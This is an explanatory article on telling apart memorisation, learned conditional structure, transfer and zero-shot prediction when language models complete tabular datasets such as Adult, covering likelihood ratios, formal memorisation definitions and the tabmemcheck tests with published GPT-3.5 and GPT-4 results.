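# Telling memorisation, transfer and learning apart when a language model completes a dataset it may have seen

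## Four explanations for a correct completion

Dataset completion is the task of supplying a missing value, row or label of a dataset from the part that remains visible. Large language models can often do this, and on some well-known datasets they do it almost without error. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024) sets out four possible explanations. The model may have memorised the file during training, it may have learned how the columns of that dataset depend on one another, it may apply what it learned from similar datasets, or it may predict well in general. Researchers have since tried a range of tests to tell these explanations apart.

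Most of those tests use tables of rows and columns. *When Tables Leak* (2025), a study of language models that generate artificial tables, gives a good reason for this. People can express the same idea in many ways, so it is often unclear whether a model has memorised a sentence or learned the idea, whereas a string of digits either matches the original or doesn't. An experimenter can also change a value or rename a column while barely changing the underlying prediction problem, which is hard to do with an essay.

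### From table to text

The Adult dataset, for example, was for many years one of the most popular in machine learning. *Adult* (1996), its official page in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) data repository, describes 48,842 people whose records Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 US census database. Fourteen columns hold features, or descriptive data, such as age, education and weekly working hours. The remaining column holds the label, the value to predict, which is whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year.

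A language model takes in text, so someone has to write the table out. The usual way is a CSV file (for "comma-separated values"), a plain text document with one line per row and commas between the values, often with the column names on the first line. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has a copy of Adult whose first row begins:

`39, State-gov, 77516, Bachelors, 13, Never-married, ...`

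The row describes a 39-year-old man with a bachelor's degree who has never married and works 40 hours a week in a clerical job for a state government. The 13 repeats his education as a number. The row also lists his place in the household (`Not-in-family`) and a capital gain of $2,174. The last value, `<=50K`, is the label and means that he earns at most $50,000.

A good deal of evidence depends on the third value, 77516, which comes from the column `fnlwgt`, short for "final weight". A weight is the number of people in the population that one survey record represents, as UCI's *Census-Income Database* explains for a related dataset. According to the notes that accompany Adult (Grinnell College keeps a copy), people with similar demographic characteristics should have similar weights, but only within one state. Adult has no column for the state, so the rest of the row narrows the weight down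 very little. Across the file, the values run from about 12,300 to 1.48 million.

Such files reach training data because developers gather text from public web pages and public code, both of which contain many tables. Eggert, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *TabLib*, extracted 627 million tables from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About 122 million of these were CSV tables from GitHub, against some 91,000 from Common Crawl, where most tables are part of a web page. Only about 201 million of the 627 million tables differed in content, since people copy popular data files from project to project. A model is more likely to memorise a text that appears repeatedly in its training data.

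Parts of a table also appear in other documents. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, prints the first rows of Adult. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the developers of StarCoder 2, a language model for code, kept the printed results when they collected notebooks (documents that mix code, text and output). If a notebook from the data-science site Kaggle loaded a CSV file that they could download, they also added the file's column names and four sample rows to the training text. This worked for 8.6% of the Kaggle notebooks.

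Contamination occurs when the data used to test a model were also in its training data. The training cut-off, the date after which nothing entered the training data, gives some protection, since a dataset that first appeared later cannot have been included. However, versions of a model with the same name can have different cut-offs. Early versions of GPT-4 had a cut-off in 2021, while a later one was trained on data up to December 2023.

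### Asking for a missing value

A researcher asks a model for a missing value by writing a prompt (the text the model receives) that leaves the value out. The prompt can end partway through the CSV line, after `Bachelors,`, or it can name the columns, as in `Age = 39, WorkClass = State-gov`, and ask for the income. The model generates its answer one token at a time (a token is a short chunk of text, such as a word or a few digits), using probabilities it computes for each next token from all the text before it. Unless the model has a search tool, any information in the answer that is not in the prompt must come from its parameters, the numbers set by training.

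Some values are easy to guess. The marginal distribution of a column is how often each value occurs in it, ignoring the other columns. In Adult, 76.07% of the people earn at most $50,000, so a program that always answers `<=50K` is right about three times in four without having learned anything about any individual. The conditional distribution is how often each value occurs, given the values of the other columns. The number 13 is one of sixteen possible values in its column, but it is the only value that occurs with `Bachelors`.

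Prompts often contain more than the question. A few-shot prompt shows a small number of solved examples first; Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in a second, longer paper called *Elephants Never Forget*, used twenty rows with their labels. A model can infer a rule from such examples with no change to its parameters, and researchers call this in-context learning. *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on models built for tables, gives the ideal form of the prediction. If there are only so many rules that the columns could follow, it comes to a sum:

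$$P(v \mid r, E) = \sum_{k} P(v \mid r, h_k)\, P(h_k \mid E)$$

Here $v$ is the missing value, $r$ is the rest of its row, and $E$ is the set of solved examples. Each $h_k$ is one way the columns might be related. The formula weights the prediction from each $h_k$ by how plausible that $h_k$ is given the examples, then adds up the results. A trained model only approximates this, and a general language model may approximate it badly.

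The four explanations exclude in-context learning because Bordt, Nori and Caruana took the solved examples in their prompts from other datasets, so the model could not learn the tested dataset from the prompt. If a test on Adult used examples from Adult in the prompt, in-context learning would be a fifth possible explanation.

### The four explanations

The list comes from an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first few values of a row and asked for the rest. They then considered what could explain a valid answer.

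The model may have memorised the observations verbatim. For example, when given everything in the first row except the weight, it writes 77516. It could not work out that number from knowledge of the American labour market, so it must have seen it before. The original wording refers to memorising all the observations, but a model can also have memorised only a few rows, or part of one.

The model may instead have learned from this dataset how the columns relate to one another, without memorising the rows. It writes 13 after `Bachelors` because the two often appeared together. For a man who has never married, it gives `Husband` a very low probability and `Not-in-family` a fairly high one. For the weight column, it produces a number of a plausible size that is almost certainly wrong. It would do about equally well on people from the same population who are not in the file.

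Transfer learning doesn't require the model to have seen Adult. A model trained on the Census-Income Database, which holds 41 variables from the 1994 and 1995 surveys, could apply much of what it learned there to Adult, such as what clerical workers tend to earn. It would get the 13 right only if some other dataset used the same code. Some developers train models specifically for transfer. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) introduced Tabula-8B, a version of the language model Llama 3 trained further on about 4 million tables. Without any solved examples, it scored 17 percentage points above random guessing on 329 test tables.

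The model may also be a strong general-purpose predictor. Zero-shot prediction means predicting from general knowledge and reasoning, without solved examples and without having learned from the dataset or a closely related one. A well-read person who had never opened a census file would guess that an unmarried clerk working 40 hours a week earned less than $50,000 in 1994, and a language model can do the same. But that person might well enter a bachelor's degree as 16, the usual years of schooling, where the file has 13.

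Bordt and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2023 could complete every column of a table well by transfer or general prediction alone. They argued that most tables contain some columns that are rare elsewhere or follow a peculiar pattern. The code 13 is one example. But the argument applies only to a table as a whole. All four explanations remain possible for a single easy column, such as native country, and fewer columns will be hard to predict for a model that is better at prediction than GPT-4 was.

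Some completions fit more than one explanation. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) examined a test in which Tabula-8B had to name the weekday of a workout from its date and other details. They searched the training data for the workout records and found none, but they did find 844 records in unrelated tables that contained both the date 30 November 2021 and the word "Tuesday". A model that recalls this pairing has memorised it from tables outside the dataset under test, so its answer could also be classed as transfer. Gorla and Puduppully call this task leakage and count it as contamination, which is a broader use of the word than usual.

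### Knowledge, learning and memorisation

Bordt, Nori and Caruana separately distinguished knowledge about a dataset, learning from it and memorising it. Knowledge covers facts such as who collected the data and when, the column names and the values each column permits. A model has learned from a dataset if it can perform tasks that depend on the joint probability distribution behind it, meaning how often each combination of values occurs in the population the rows come from. It has memorised the dataset if it contains more information about the rows than sampling from that distribution could provide, such as a measurement to the last decimal place. By this standard the weight is a clear case of memorisation, because fresh samples from the population of 1994 would not reveal which weight the file gives this particular clerk.

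Memorisation in this sense matches the explanation of the same name. Learning only roughly matches learned conditional structure, because Bordt and colleagues define learning as an ability, and an ability can have several origins. For example, a model trained only on the Census-Income Database would pass some of the same tasks. Transfer and zero-shot prediction have no category here because Bordt and colleagues meant knowledge, learning and memorisation as types of contamination, in a broad sense of the word, and a model can transfer or predict well without any contamination.

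Knowledge is not one of the four explanations, because column names alone are not enough to fill in a cell. It does make the task easier, since a model that knows the eight permitted values of `workclass` has only seven wrong answers to choose from instead of an unlimited number. A model can also have knowledge of a dataset without showing signs of memorisation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could list the column names of FICO, a credit dataset that people can download only after signing an agreement, but the memorisation tests gave no evidence that either model had stored its rows.

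### What each explanation predicts

Changing the data helps distinguish the possible explanations when a model predicts income in Adult well. In their second paper, Bordt and colleagues changed numbers by about 1%, altering at least one digit in every nonzero value, so that 77516 might become 78516. The clerk's likely income stays the same, but the line no longer matches the file. They also renamed columns and recoded values, turning `United-States` into `USA`. They used ACS Income as a new dataset on the same subject, building it from a 2022 US survey with a method that other researchers had designed to produce data resembling Adult. Finally, they invented data by generating random numbers under column names such as X1 and X2, with labels that followed an arbitrary rule.

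| Explanation | Values slightly changed | Columns renamed, meaning kept | New dataset, same subject | Invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | Score falls | Score may fall, less so if the values still identify the row | No help | No help |
| Learned conditional structure | Score holds | Score holds if the model can match new names to old | Helps where the same relations apply | No help |
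| Transfer | Score holds | Score holds | Helps about as much as on the old dataset | No help |
| Zero-shot prediction | Score holds | Score holds | Helps about as much as on the old dataset | No help |

The invented data in the last column measure in-context learning more or less alone. If the rule behind the labels is arbitrary, nothing the model learned in training, about census data or anything else, can give it the answer, so a score above chance must come from the examples in the prompt.

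The rows for transfer and zero-shot prediction are almost the same, so any test that works only on the questions is poor at separating them. They differ in whether the model was trained on a related dataset. Telling them apart requires searching the training data or controlling it.

The predictions for verbatim memorisation are also less firm than the table suggests. A row with a few altered digits can remain recognisable, so a steady score does not rule out memorisation. A score can also fall for other reasons, for example because the model handles longer column names or fewer decimals less well. Any change in score should therefore be compared with the change on datasets that the model cannot have seen. If small alterations lower the score on the old datasets but not on the new ones, difficulty with the format is a poor explanation for the drop.

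### Several explanations at once

More than one explanation can apply to the same dataset. Bordt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate artificial rows of the Adult dataset and compared them with the real ones. None was an exact copy, but the average artificial row shared 13.3 of its 15 values with the closest real row. Most of this overlap reflects how similar the real rows are to each other, since the average real row already shares 12.7 values with its nearest neighbour. The models consistently failed to reproduce the weight column, but they filled the other columns with plausible and often matching values.

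With California Housing, a dataset of house prices by district, GPT-3.5 had by contrast apparently memorised single values and learned how to combine them. More than 99% of the individual values it generated occurred somewhere in the real file, but the average artificial row shared only 3.1 of its 10 values with the closest real row, almost exactly as real rows do with each other. The correlations between columns were also close to the real ones.

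The explanation can also change from row to row. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could continue Adult from its opening lines, including the weights, but could not supply the weights of rows elsewhere in the file. Bordt and colleagues suspect that this is because data scientists often print the first few rows of a table in their notebooks with `head()`. The 39-year-old clerk is therefore an untypical case. A model that returns his weight has certainly seen his row somewhere, perhaps in a tutorial, but it may have stored little else of the file.

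Differences in performance between columns can be evidence about memorisation. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models predicted some columns of a dataset far better than others, given the rest of the row, and infers that they had not memorised the rows perfectly. This inference is sound, because a model with perfect recall of every row would do well on every column. But it does not rule out partial memorisation, which is what the opening rows of Adult show.

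### Why the explanation matters

People test models on old datasets to estimate how the models will do on new ones, and a score that depends on memory is useless for that. The best-known example is the Titanic dataset, where the task is to predict which passengers survived. In 2023 GPT-4 got 98% right when given twenty solved examples. A gradient-boosted tree, a standard method for tables, got 84%, even though it had trained on every row outside the test set. On Spaceship Titanic, a made-up counterpart that appeared after GPT-4's training cut-off, GPT-4 got 69% and the tree got 80%. Bordt and colleagues remark that without checks for memorisation they might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 often beats traditional methods.

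A score that comes from learned conditional structure deserves more trust, within limits. It may carry over to new rows from the same source, so a model that learned the structure of the Adult dataset might do well on other Americans in 1994. It might not do well on incomes today, and the score may be too high even for 1994, because the model's training data included the test rows. A score that comes from transfer is evidence that the model can predict more broadly, on new datasets similar to some in its training data. A score that comes from zero-shot prediction is evidence of the broadest ability, which extends to any subject on which the model has useful general knowledge.

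The problem persists in recent models. Gorla and Puduppully found all 753 rows of a test on women's employment, including the answers, in Tabula-8B's training data, so its 99.6% accuracy on that test is little evidence of how well it handles unseen tables. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 prompts that left out every example of one category. The model still assigned that category almost perfectly in two classic datasets, one on iris flowers and one on breast cancer. After this and other checks, they kept 11 of their 19 datasets for the main analysis.

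## How much a correct answer can prove

A correct value is evidence of memory only to the extent that a good predictor without memory would have missed it. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of a correct answer if the model has memorised values from the file, divided by the probability of a correct answer if the model has memorised none of them but predicts as well as the rest of the row allows.

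A model that has memorised part of a file still has to guess where its memory fails. Let $m$ be the probability that memory supplies the value, and $q$ the probability that a good predictor gets it right. The model with memory is then right with probability $m + (1-m)q$, which gives these ratios for a correct and a wrong answer:

$$LR_{\text{correct}} = \frac{m+(1-m)q}{q} = 1 + m\,\frac{1-q}{q} \qquad\qquad LR_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{(1-m)(1-q)}{1-q} = 1-m$$

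A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. When $q$ is close to 1, a correct answer has a ratio close to 1 however good the memory is. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds in favour of memory, and minus one bit halves them.

### Three cells of one row

The second row of Adult, in the copy on Hugging Face, describes a 50-year-old self-employed manager. Its values include `Bachelors`, `13`, `Husband`, `Male` and the weight 83311. Suppose a researcher hides one cell at a time and $m$ is one half throughout.

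Once `Husband` appears in the row, the man's sex is almost certain. According to *An Algorithm for the Discovery of Independence from Data* (2021), only one of the 48,842 rows combines `Husband` with `Female`, and it is probably a mistake. YData's *census report*, an automatic summary of the dataset's 32,561 training rows, lists 13,193 husbands. A predictor that always answers `Male` after `Husband` is therefore right for at least 13,192 of those 13,193 rows.

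Anyone who knows the code can work out the education number from the education label with certainty. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) confirms that each of the 16 labels goes with exactly one number.

For the weight, we have to guess how well a predictor could do. The middle half of the weights runs from 117,827 to 237,051, a span of about 119,000 whole numbers. We assume, generously, that a predictor could use the rest of the row to narrow the weight to 20,000 equally likely values.

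| Hidden cell | $q$ | $m$ | Ratio if correct | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, given `Husband` | 0.99992 | 0.5 | 1.00004 | 0.00005 |
| Education number, given `Bachelors` | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight, given the rest of the row | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 13.3 |

The result for the weight doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If memory supplies the value only one time in ten, a correct weight still provides 11 bits of evidence. If the predictor knows how often each weight occurs in the file, its chance of guessing correctly rises to at most 13 in 32,561, because the most common weights occur 13 times each. A correct weight then still provides about 10 bits.

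These figures measure how much the odds should change, so they have to be combined with prior odds. Someone who put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against memory should put them at about 10 to 1 in favour after seeing one correct weight.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the rival chosen for comparison. Two thirds of the people in the training part are men, so a researcher who compared the model with random draws from the marginal distribution would credit each correct `Male` with 0.32 bits. A hundred husbands would then add up to 32 bits, or odds of about four billion to one, even if the model had learned only that husbands are men.

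A correct education number is evidence that the model has seen this coding scheme, in Adult or in a related dataset, but not that it remembers this man. A predictor that knows the codes run from 1 to 16, but not which label has which code, would write 13 with a probability of about one in sixteen. Relative to that predictor, a correct 13 provides up to 4 bits of evidence that the model has seen the scheme.

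### Adding up over many rows

If the answers on different rows are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply, so their bits add. With $m$ at one half, each correct weight adds 13.3 bits and each wrong one subtracts 1. A model that gets two weights right out of twenty therefore scores 8.6 bits, or odds of about 380 to 1. But two out of twenty is a poor result for a model that remembers half the file. With $m$ at one tenth, the same answers give 19.2 bits.

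Correct answers in easy cells provide very little evidence, even when added together. If a model gave the right sex for 13,192 male husbands, those answers would provide 0.72 bits in total. If it also answered `Female` for the one husband recorded as female, that answer would provide at least 12.7 bits, because a good predictor would almost never give it. How much a cell can prove therefore depends on its row as well as its column.

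Correct answers are often not independent of each other. Four correct education numbers for four graduates prove no more than one, because a model that knows the code for one graduate knows it for all. A model that remembers one of Adult's much-copied opening rows probably remembers the next, so ten correct weights from that stretch are excellent evidence about those ten rows but weak evidence about the other 48,832. To support a conclusion about the whole file, the tested rows need to be drawn at random.

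### Formal definitions of memorisation

Outside worked examples, nobody knows $q$ exactly. Definitions of memorisation differ mainly in what they put in its place.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines extractable memorisation without it. A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data $D$ contain $s$ directly after some string $p$ of $k$ tokens, and the model $f$ continues $p$ with $s$ when it always picks the most likely next token:

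$$p\,\|\,s \in D, \qquad |p| = k, \qquad f(p) = s$$

If Adult is in the training data, the `13` after `Bachelors` can meet this definition just as the weight can. The same problem arises with other predictable text, which a model may complete without having seen the exact sequence. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted the exact sequences that a model had completed from the training data and trained a new model. It still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences, because of near-duplicates, shorter overlaps and easily continued patterns.

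Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, add a second condition, that the continuation must be much more likely after its own context than after contexts drawn at random from the training data, so that $P(s \mid p)/P(s)$ exceeds some threshold. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would otherwise have counted as memorised failed this condition.

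Dividing a value's probability in context by its overall probability helps with phrases that are common everywhere, but it helps less with tables. About 16% of the people in Adult's training part have the education number 13, so a model that has learned that `Bachelors` is coded as 13 makes that number about six times as likely after `Bachelors` as in general. Whether this ratio counts as memorisation depends on the threshold, but a model can produce it just by learning how the two columns are related.

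Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, avoided the problem by planting the data themselves. They inserted a random sequence, called a canary, into the training text. One canary was "The random number is 281265017". After training they ranked it by probability among all the sequences they could have inserted, a set $R$ of a billion in this case. Its exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

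This canary ranked first, which gives it the maximum exposure of about 30 bits. Because the researchers drew the number at random, a model that has not memorised it can rank it highly only by luck. The probability of reaching an exposure of $b$ bits this way is at most $2^{-b}$. Exposure therefore separates memorisation from all the other explanations, but only for planted sequences.

Adult's weights are the nearest thing to natural canaries, but they were not drawn uniformly from a list, so a weight can rank high simply because its size is plausible. The score also depends on the list of alternatives, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out for exposure in general. The maximum is 14.4 bits if the alternatives are the 21,648 different weights in the training part, and 20.5 bits if they are all the whole numbers between the smallest and largest weights.

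Retraining offers another way to find out what a model would predict without memory. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of an item $x$ as the expected performance on $x$ of models that trained on it, minus that of models that did not:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

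Here $S$ is a random part of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the performance measure, in their case the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Removing the manager's row should barely change the prediction of `Male` or 13, because thousands of other rows support them, while the prediction of 83311 could become much less accurate. A low value is ambiguous, because Zhang and colleagues found low values both for text with many near-duplicates, where the remaining copies make up for the missing one, and for very hard text that models failed to learn even when they trained on it. For a file as widely copied as Adult, an experimenter would have to remove every copy.

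Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, split what a model contains about its data into unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular dataset, and generalisation, which is information about the process that generated it. Their example of generalisation is a model that gives the value of $2^{100}$. The answer has 31 digits, but a model that can multiply need not have stored them. In terms of uncertainty $H$, measured in bits, unintended memorisation is

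$$\text{mem}_U = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat\Theta)$$

where $X$ is the data, $\Theta$ is the true process and $\hat\Theta$ is the trained model. It is the uncertainty about the data that the trained model removes for someone who already knows the process. This puts a formula to the definition of memorisation that Bordt and colleagues give in words.

For a single item, Morris and colleagues replace the unknown process with a reference model $\theta$. Their estimate then comes to

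$$\text{mem}_U(x) \approx \max\left(0,\; \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid \hat\theta)}{p(x \mid \theta)}\right)$$

This is a log likelihood ratio that cannot fall below zero. If the trained model gives 83311 a probability of one half and the reference gives it one in 20,000, the result is 13.3 bits, as in the worked example.

The weak point of this estimate is the reference. For random strings, Morris and colleagues knew the true generating process, but for ordinary text they used a larger model trained on a much wider collection that included the same data. Such a model was probably trained on Adult too. If it has also memorised the weight, both models give the weight similar probabilities and the estimated memorisation is close to zero.

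We can't rule out memory by arguing that a model is too small to hold the file. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At 14.3 bits for each weight in the file, the whole column in the training part would fit into about 130,000 parameters, and current models have billions.

The definitions classify the cells of the manager's row as follows, assuming that Adult was in the training data and that the model completes the cell correctly with high probability:

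| Definition | What stands in for the good predictor | 13 after `Bachelors` | The weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractable memorisation | Nothing | Memorised | Memorised |
| Canary exposure | Randomly drawn alternatives | Does not apply | Applies only roughly |
| Counterfactual memorisation | Models that trained without the row | Not memorised | Memorised, unless other copies remain |
| Unintended memorisation | A reference model | Not memorised, if the reference knows the code | Memorised, unless the reference has memorised it too |

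### Transfer and zero-shot prediction

None of these definitions separates transfer from zero-shot prediction. Generalisation, as Morris and colleagues define it, includes both, as well as much learned conditional structure, because a reference model can learn from any source how education relates to income.

The counterfactual approach gets further if the experimenter removes more than one row. Let $a(D)$ be the expected accuracy on a cell after training on the data $D$. Taking out the row shows what memory of it contributed. Taking out the rest of Adult as well shows what the model had learned from the other rows. Any accuracy that remains comes from transfer or zero-shot prediction, and to separate those the experimenter would have to remove the related datasets:

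$$T(\delta) = a(D \setminus \text{Adult}) - a(D \setminus N_\delta)$$

Here $N_\delta$ is the Adult dataset together with everything in the training data within a distance $\delta$ of it. $T(\delta)$ is the contribution of transfer, and the accuracy left after removing $N_\delta$ is zero-shot prediction. The division between the two depends on how one measures distance and on the choice of $\delta$. Nothing counts as transfer when $\delta$ is zero, and everything does when $\delta$ is large enough, since all general knowledge in a language model comes from some document.

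There is no obvious right way to measure how close training material is to the dataset being tested. The Census-Income Database is close to Adult by any standard. A household survey from Brazil might have similar columns but a different relation between schooling and pay, and a newspaper article about American clerks' wages might describe the relation without containing a table. Until researchers choose a measure, they can describe the same result as either transfer or zero-shot prediction.

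### When memory is part of learning

It is tempting to treat memory as the opposite of genuine learning. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate learning can require it. Feldman's concern is the memorisation of labels. For a dataset $S$ and an example with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is the amount by which the example's presence raises the probability that the trained model $h$ gets its label right:

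$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Zhang and colleagues later adapted this definition to text.

The argument starts from the fact that many populations have a long tail, with a few common groups and many rare ones, so a sample will contain some groups only once. In Adult's training set, for example, only 23 people are categorised as having a spouse in the armed forces, and dividing them by age and occupation would probably leave most groups with a single member. Some single examples come from groups common enough to appear again in new data, while others are oddities that never will. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, so a learner has to store the labels of the oddities too in order to do well on the groups that return.

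Feldman puts a price on not doing so:

$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of single examples misclassified}$$

The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once in the sample. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 groups and $n = 50{,}000$ examples, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common group is proportional to $1/i$. Each example that the learner fails to fit then lowers accuracy by at least about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples appear only once. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the examples that appear only once has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

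The result assumes that storing one member's label improves predictions for the rest of its group. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports support for the argument from information theory but says it is unclear how far this extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can also combine memorised rare cases to handle new ones.

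If Feldman is right, evidence of memorisation does not show that a model failed to learn. The stored income of one army spouse counts as memory under the counterfactual definition, but it may also be the best available basis for predicting the income of the next one. By contrast, storing the weight 83311 does not help predict anyone else's. There is also no case for storing the one female husband, because Feldman's argument covers rare groups, and memorising a mislabelled example in a common group is unnecessary and can do harm.

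Even useful memory spoils a benchmark score, though, if it covers the test rows.

### Significance and power

A highly significant test rarely gives a positive result for a model that has not memorised the dataset. A test's power is the probability that it gives a positive result for a model that has. Bordt and colleagues describe their memorisation tests as highly significant but say little is known about the tests' power.

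Suppose a researcher hides the weight in 25 random rows of the Adult dataset and treats a single correct answer as proof of memory. If a good predictor has one chance in 20,000 of being right on each row, a model without memory will pass about one in 800 such tests. This estimate depends on the values being hard to predict. Unique values are not enough, because row numbers are also unique and are easy to predict.

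The power of the same test is $1-(1-m)^{25}$, where $m is the share of the weights the model can supply. If the model can supply half of them, the test is almost certain to detect it. At 1% the test detects it 22% of the time, and at 0.1% only 2.5% of the time. The test would miss a model that could supply 11% of the weights, about 3,600 rows of the training part, about one time in twenty. The likelihood ratios show the same imbalance. With $m$ at 1%, one correct weight adds 7.7 bits of evidence for memory, while 25 wrong ones together subtract less than 0.4.

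Testing more rows helps when $m$ is small, but $m$ also depends on whether the prompt gets the model to produce what it has stored. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4 said it did not know the column names of the FICO credit dataset, and asking more questions that way would only have produced more denials. When Bordt and colleagues put examples from other datasets in the prompt, GPT-4 listed the names.

Carlini and colleagues found a similar gap in Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails. After they inserted a canary into the training data 10,000 times, its exposure reached 10 bits, meaning it was about a thousand times as likely as a random alternative, but their extraction methods did not come close to recovering it. A researcher who could see only the generated text would have found no sign of memorisation.

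Access to the model's probabilities makes a test more powerful, because they can reveal a small preference for the true value that doesn't appear in the output. Even then, Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably, from the model alone, whether an average item was included. Adult is far from average because people have copied it so often. But GPT-4 may still have stored some of the weights that it failed to supply for random rows.

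## Asking the model to reproduce the file

The most direct test for verbatim memorisation is to show a model part of a file and ask for more of it. In 2023 Bordt and colleagues designed four such tests and released them as `tabmemcheck`, a free Python package. Other researchers have since run the package on newer models, and some have written their own versions of the tests.

### The four tests

Each test starts from the dataset's CSV file and asks the model for the exact text that comes next or is missing. The model runs at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable next token.

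In the header test, the researcher cuts the file at a random point in one of the first rows, shows the model everything before the cut and asks it to continue. One prompt for Adult stops in the middle of an occupation, at `Handlers-cleane`. The model's answer begins with `rs`, finishes the row and continues with the next people in the file, including their weights. The researcher makes four such cuts, in rows 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps the best answer. The model passes if it reproduces at least the next row. Bordt and colleagues set no numerical baseline, and one is hardly necessary when the rows contain values as hard to guess as the weight. In their runs, a model reproduced either many rows or none.

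In the row completion test, a researcher shows the model consecutive rows from a random place in the file (fifteen in the published prompt) and asks for the next one. Only an exact copy of the whole row counts, so the model has to get the order of the rows right as well as their contents. The chance of succeeding without memory is close to zero for a row with a name and a ticket number, but not for Iris, a table of 150 flowers in which many rows are near-duplicates. If the rows are in random order, the researcher can also look for partial memory by checking whether the model's answers are closer to the true next row than to other rows in the file.

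The feature completion test gives the model a random row with one value missing and asks it to fill in that value. The missing value must come from a column where most values differ, such as passengers' names or measurements with many decimals. In the Adult dataset, the test uses the survey weight. An exact match counts as success, and the baseline is the small chance that a good predictor would guess the value.

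The first token test uses the same prompt as row completion but scores only the first token of the answer. A row of Adult begins with the person's age, which is far easier to guess than a weight, so this test needs an explicit baseline. If the rows are in random order, the best a model can do without having memorised them is give the most common first token every time. If the order is not random, Bordt and colleagues train ordinary classifiers to predict the token from the preceding rows and use the best score as the baseline. That baseline is 95% in California Housing and in Wine, a table of chemical measurements. This is too high for the test to detect memorisation reliably, so they did not run it on those two datasets.

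### Examples in the prompt

Developers train chat models to answer people, not to continue files, so Bordt and colleagues first show the model a few examples of the task. For the header test, as in their completion experiment, they take the examples from other datasets, which keeps the model from learning the tested dataset from the prompt. The prompt for Adult contains the opening rows of Iris and of California Housing, each cut off partway through a row and followed by the correct continuation. They chose example datasets that they knew the models had seen in training.

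The other three tests use examples from the tested dataset itself. The published prompt for Adult's weights lists five people with their weights, then a sixth without one. These examples do no harm because the weights are close to random, so five of them don't help the model work out another. Examples would ruin a test on the education number, because a single graduate's row shows the model which code graduates get.

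Including examples from the same dataset in the prompt may also help a test detect memorisation. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) cut items from four text datasets in two and asked GPT-4 to supply the second half. They counted exact and near-exact matches as memorised. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 matched between 11% and 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. With 100 or 200 examples, it matched between 24% and 75%. In two of the datasets, 25 examples produced nearly all of the increase. The examples' labels made little difference, and neither did naming the dataset once the prompt contained examples.

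Golchin and colleagues conclude that the examples help the model recall memorised data. That is probably part of the explanation, but the examples also teach the model the dataset's style. One test item begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and the missing half is "Pete is very successful." Someone who had seen a few similar pairs could write the second sentence without having seen this one, since it only repeats the last clause with a name in place of the pronoun. The dataset containing this item had the largest increase, to 75%. Repeating the experiment on text newer than GPT-4 would show how many matches the examples produce without memorisation.

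This objection is much weaker for tables with near-random values. A model can't guess the next person's body weight from other people's, however many it sees, so if it got more weights right when given more examples, that would be good evidence that it had memorised them.

### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced

Bordt and colleagues published the following counts in 2024 for 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Diabetes dataset contains medical measurements, and its near-unique column is a score for family history of diabetes, given to three decimals.

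| Dataset | Next row, GPT-3.5 | Next row, GPT-4 | Near-unique value, GPT-3.5 | Near-unique value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 238 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | No suitable column | No suitable column |
| Wine | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 77 of 178 | 131 of 178 |
| Diabetes | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 237 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
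| California Housing | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |
| FICO | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 |
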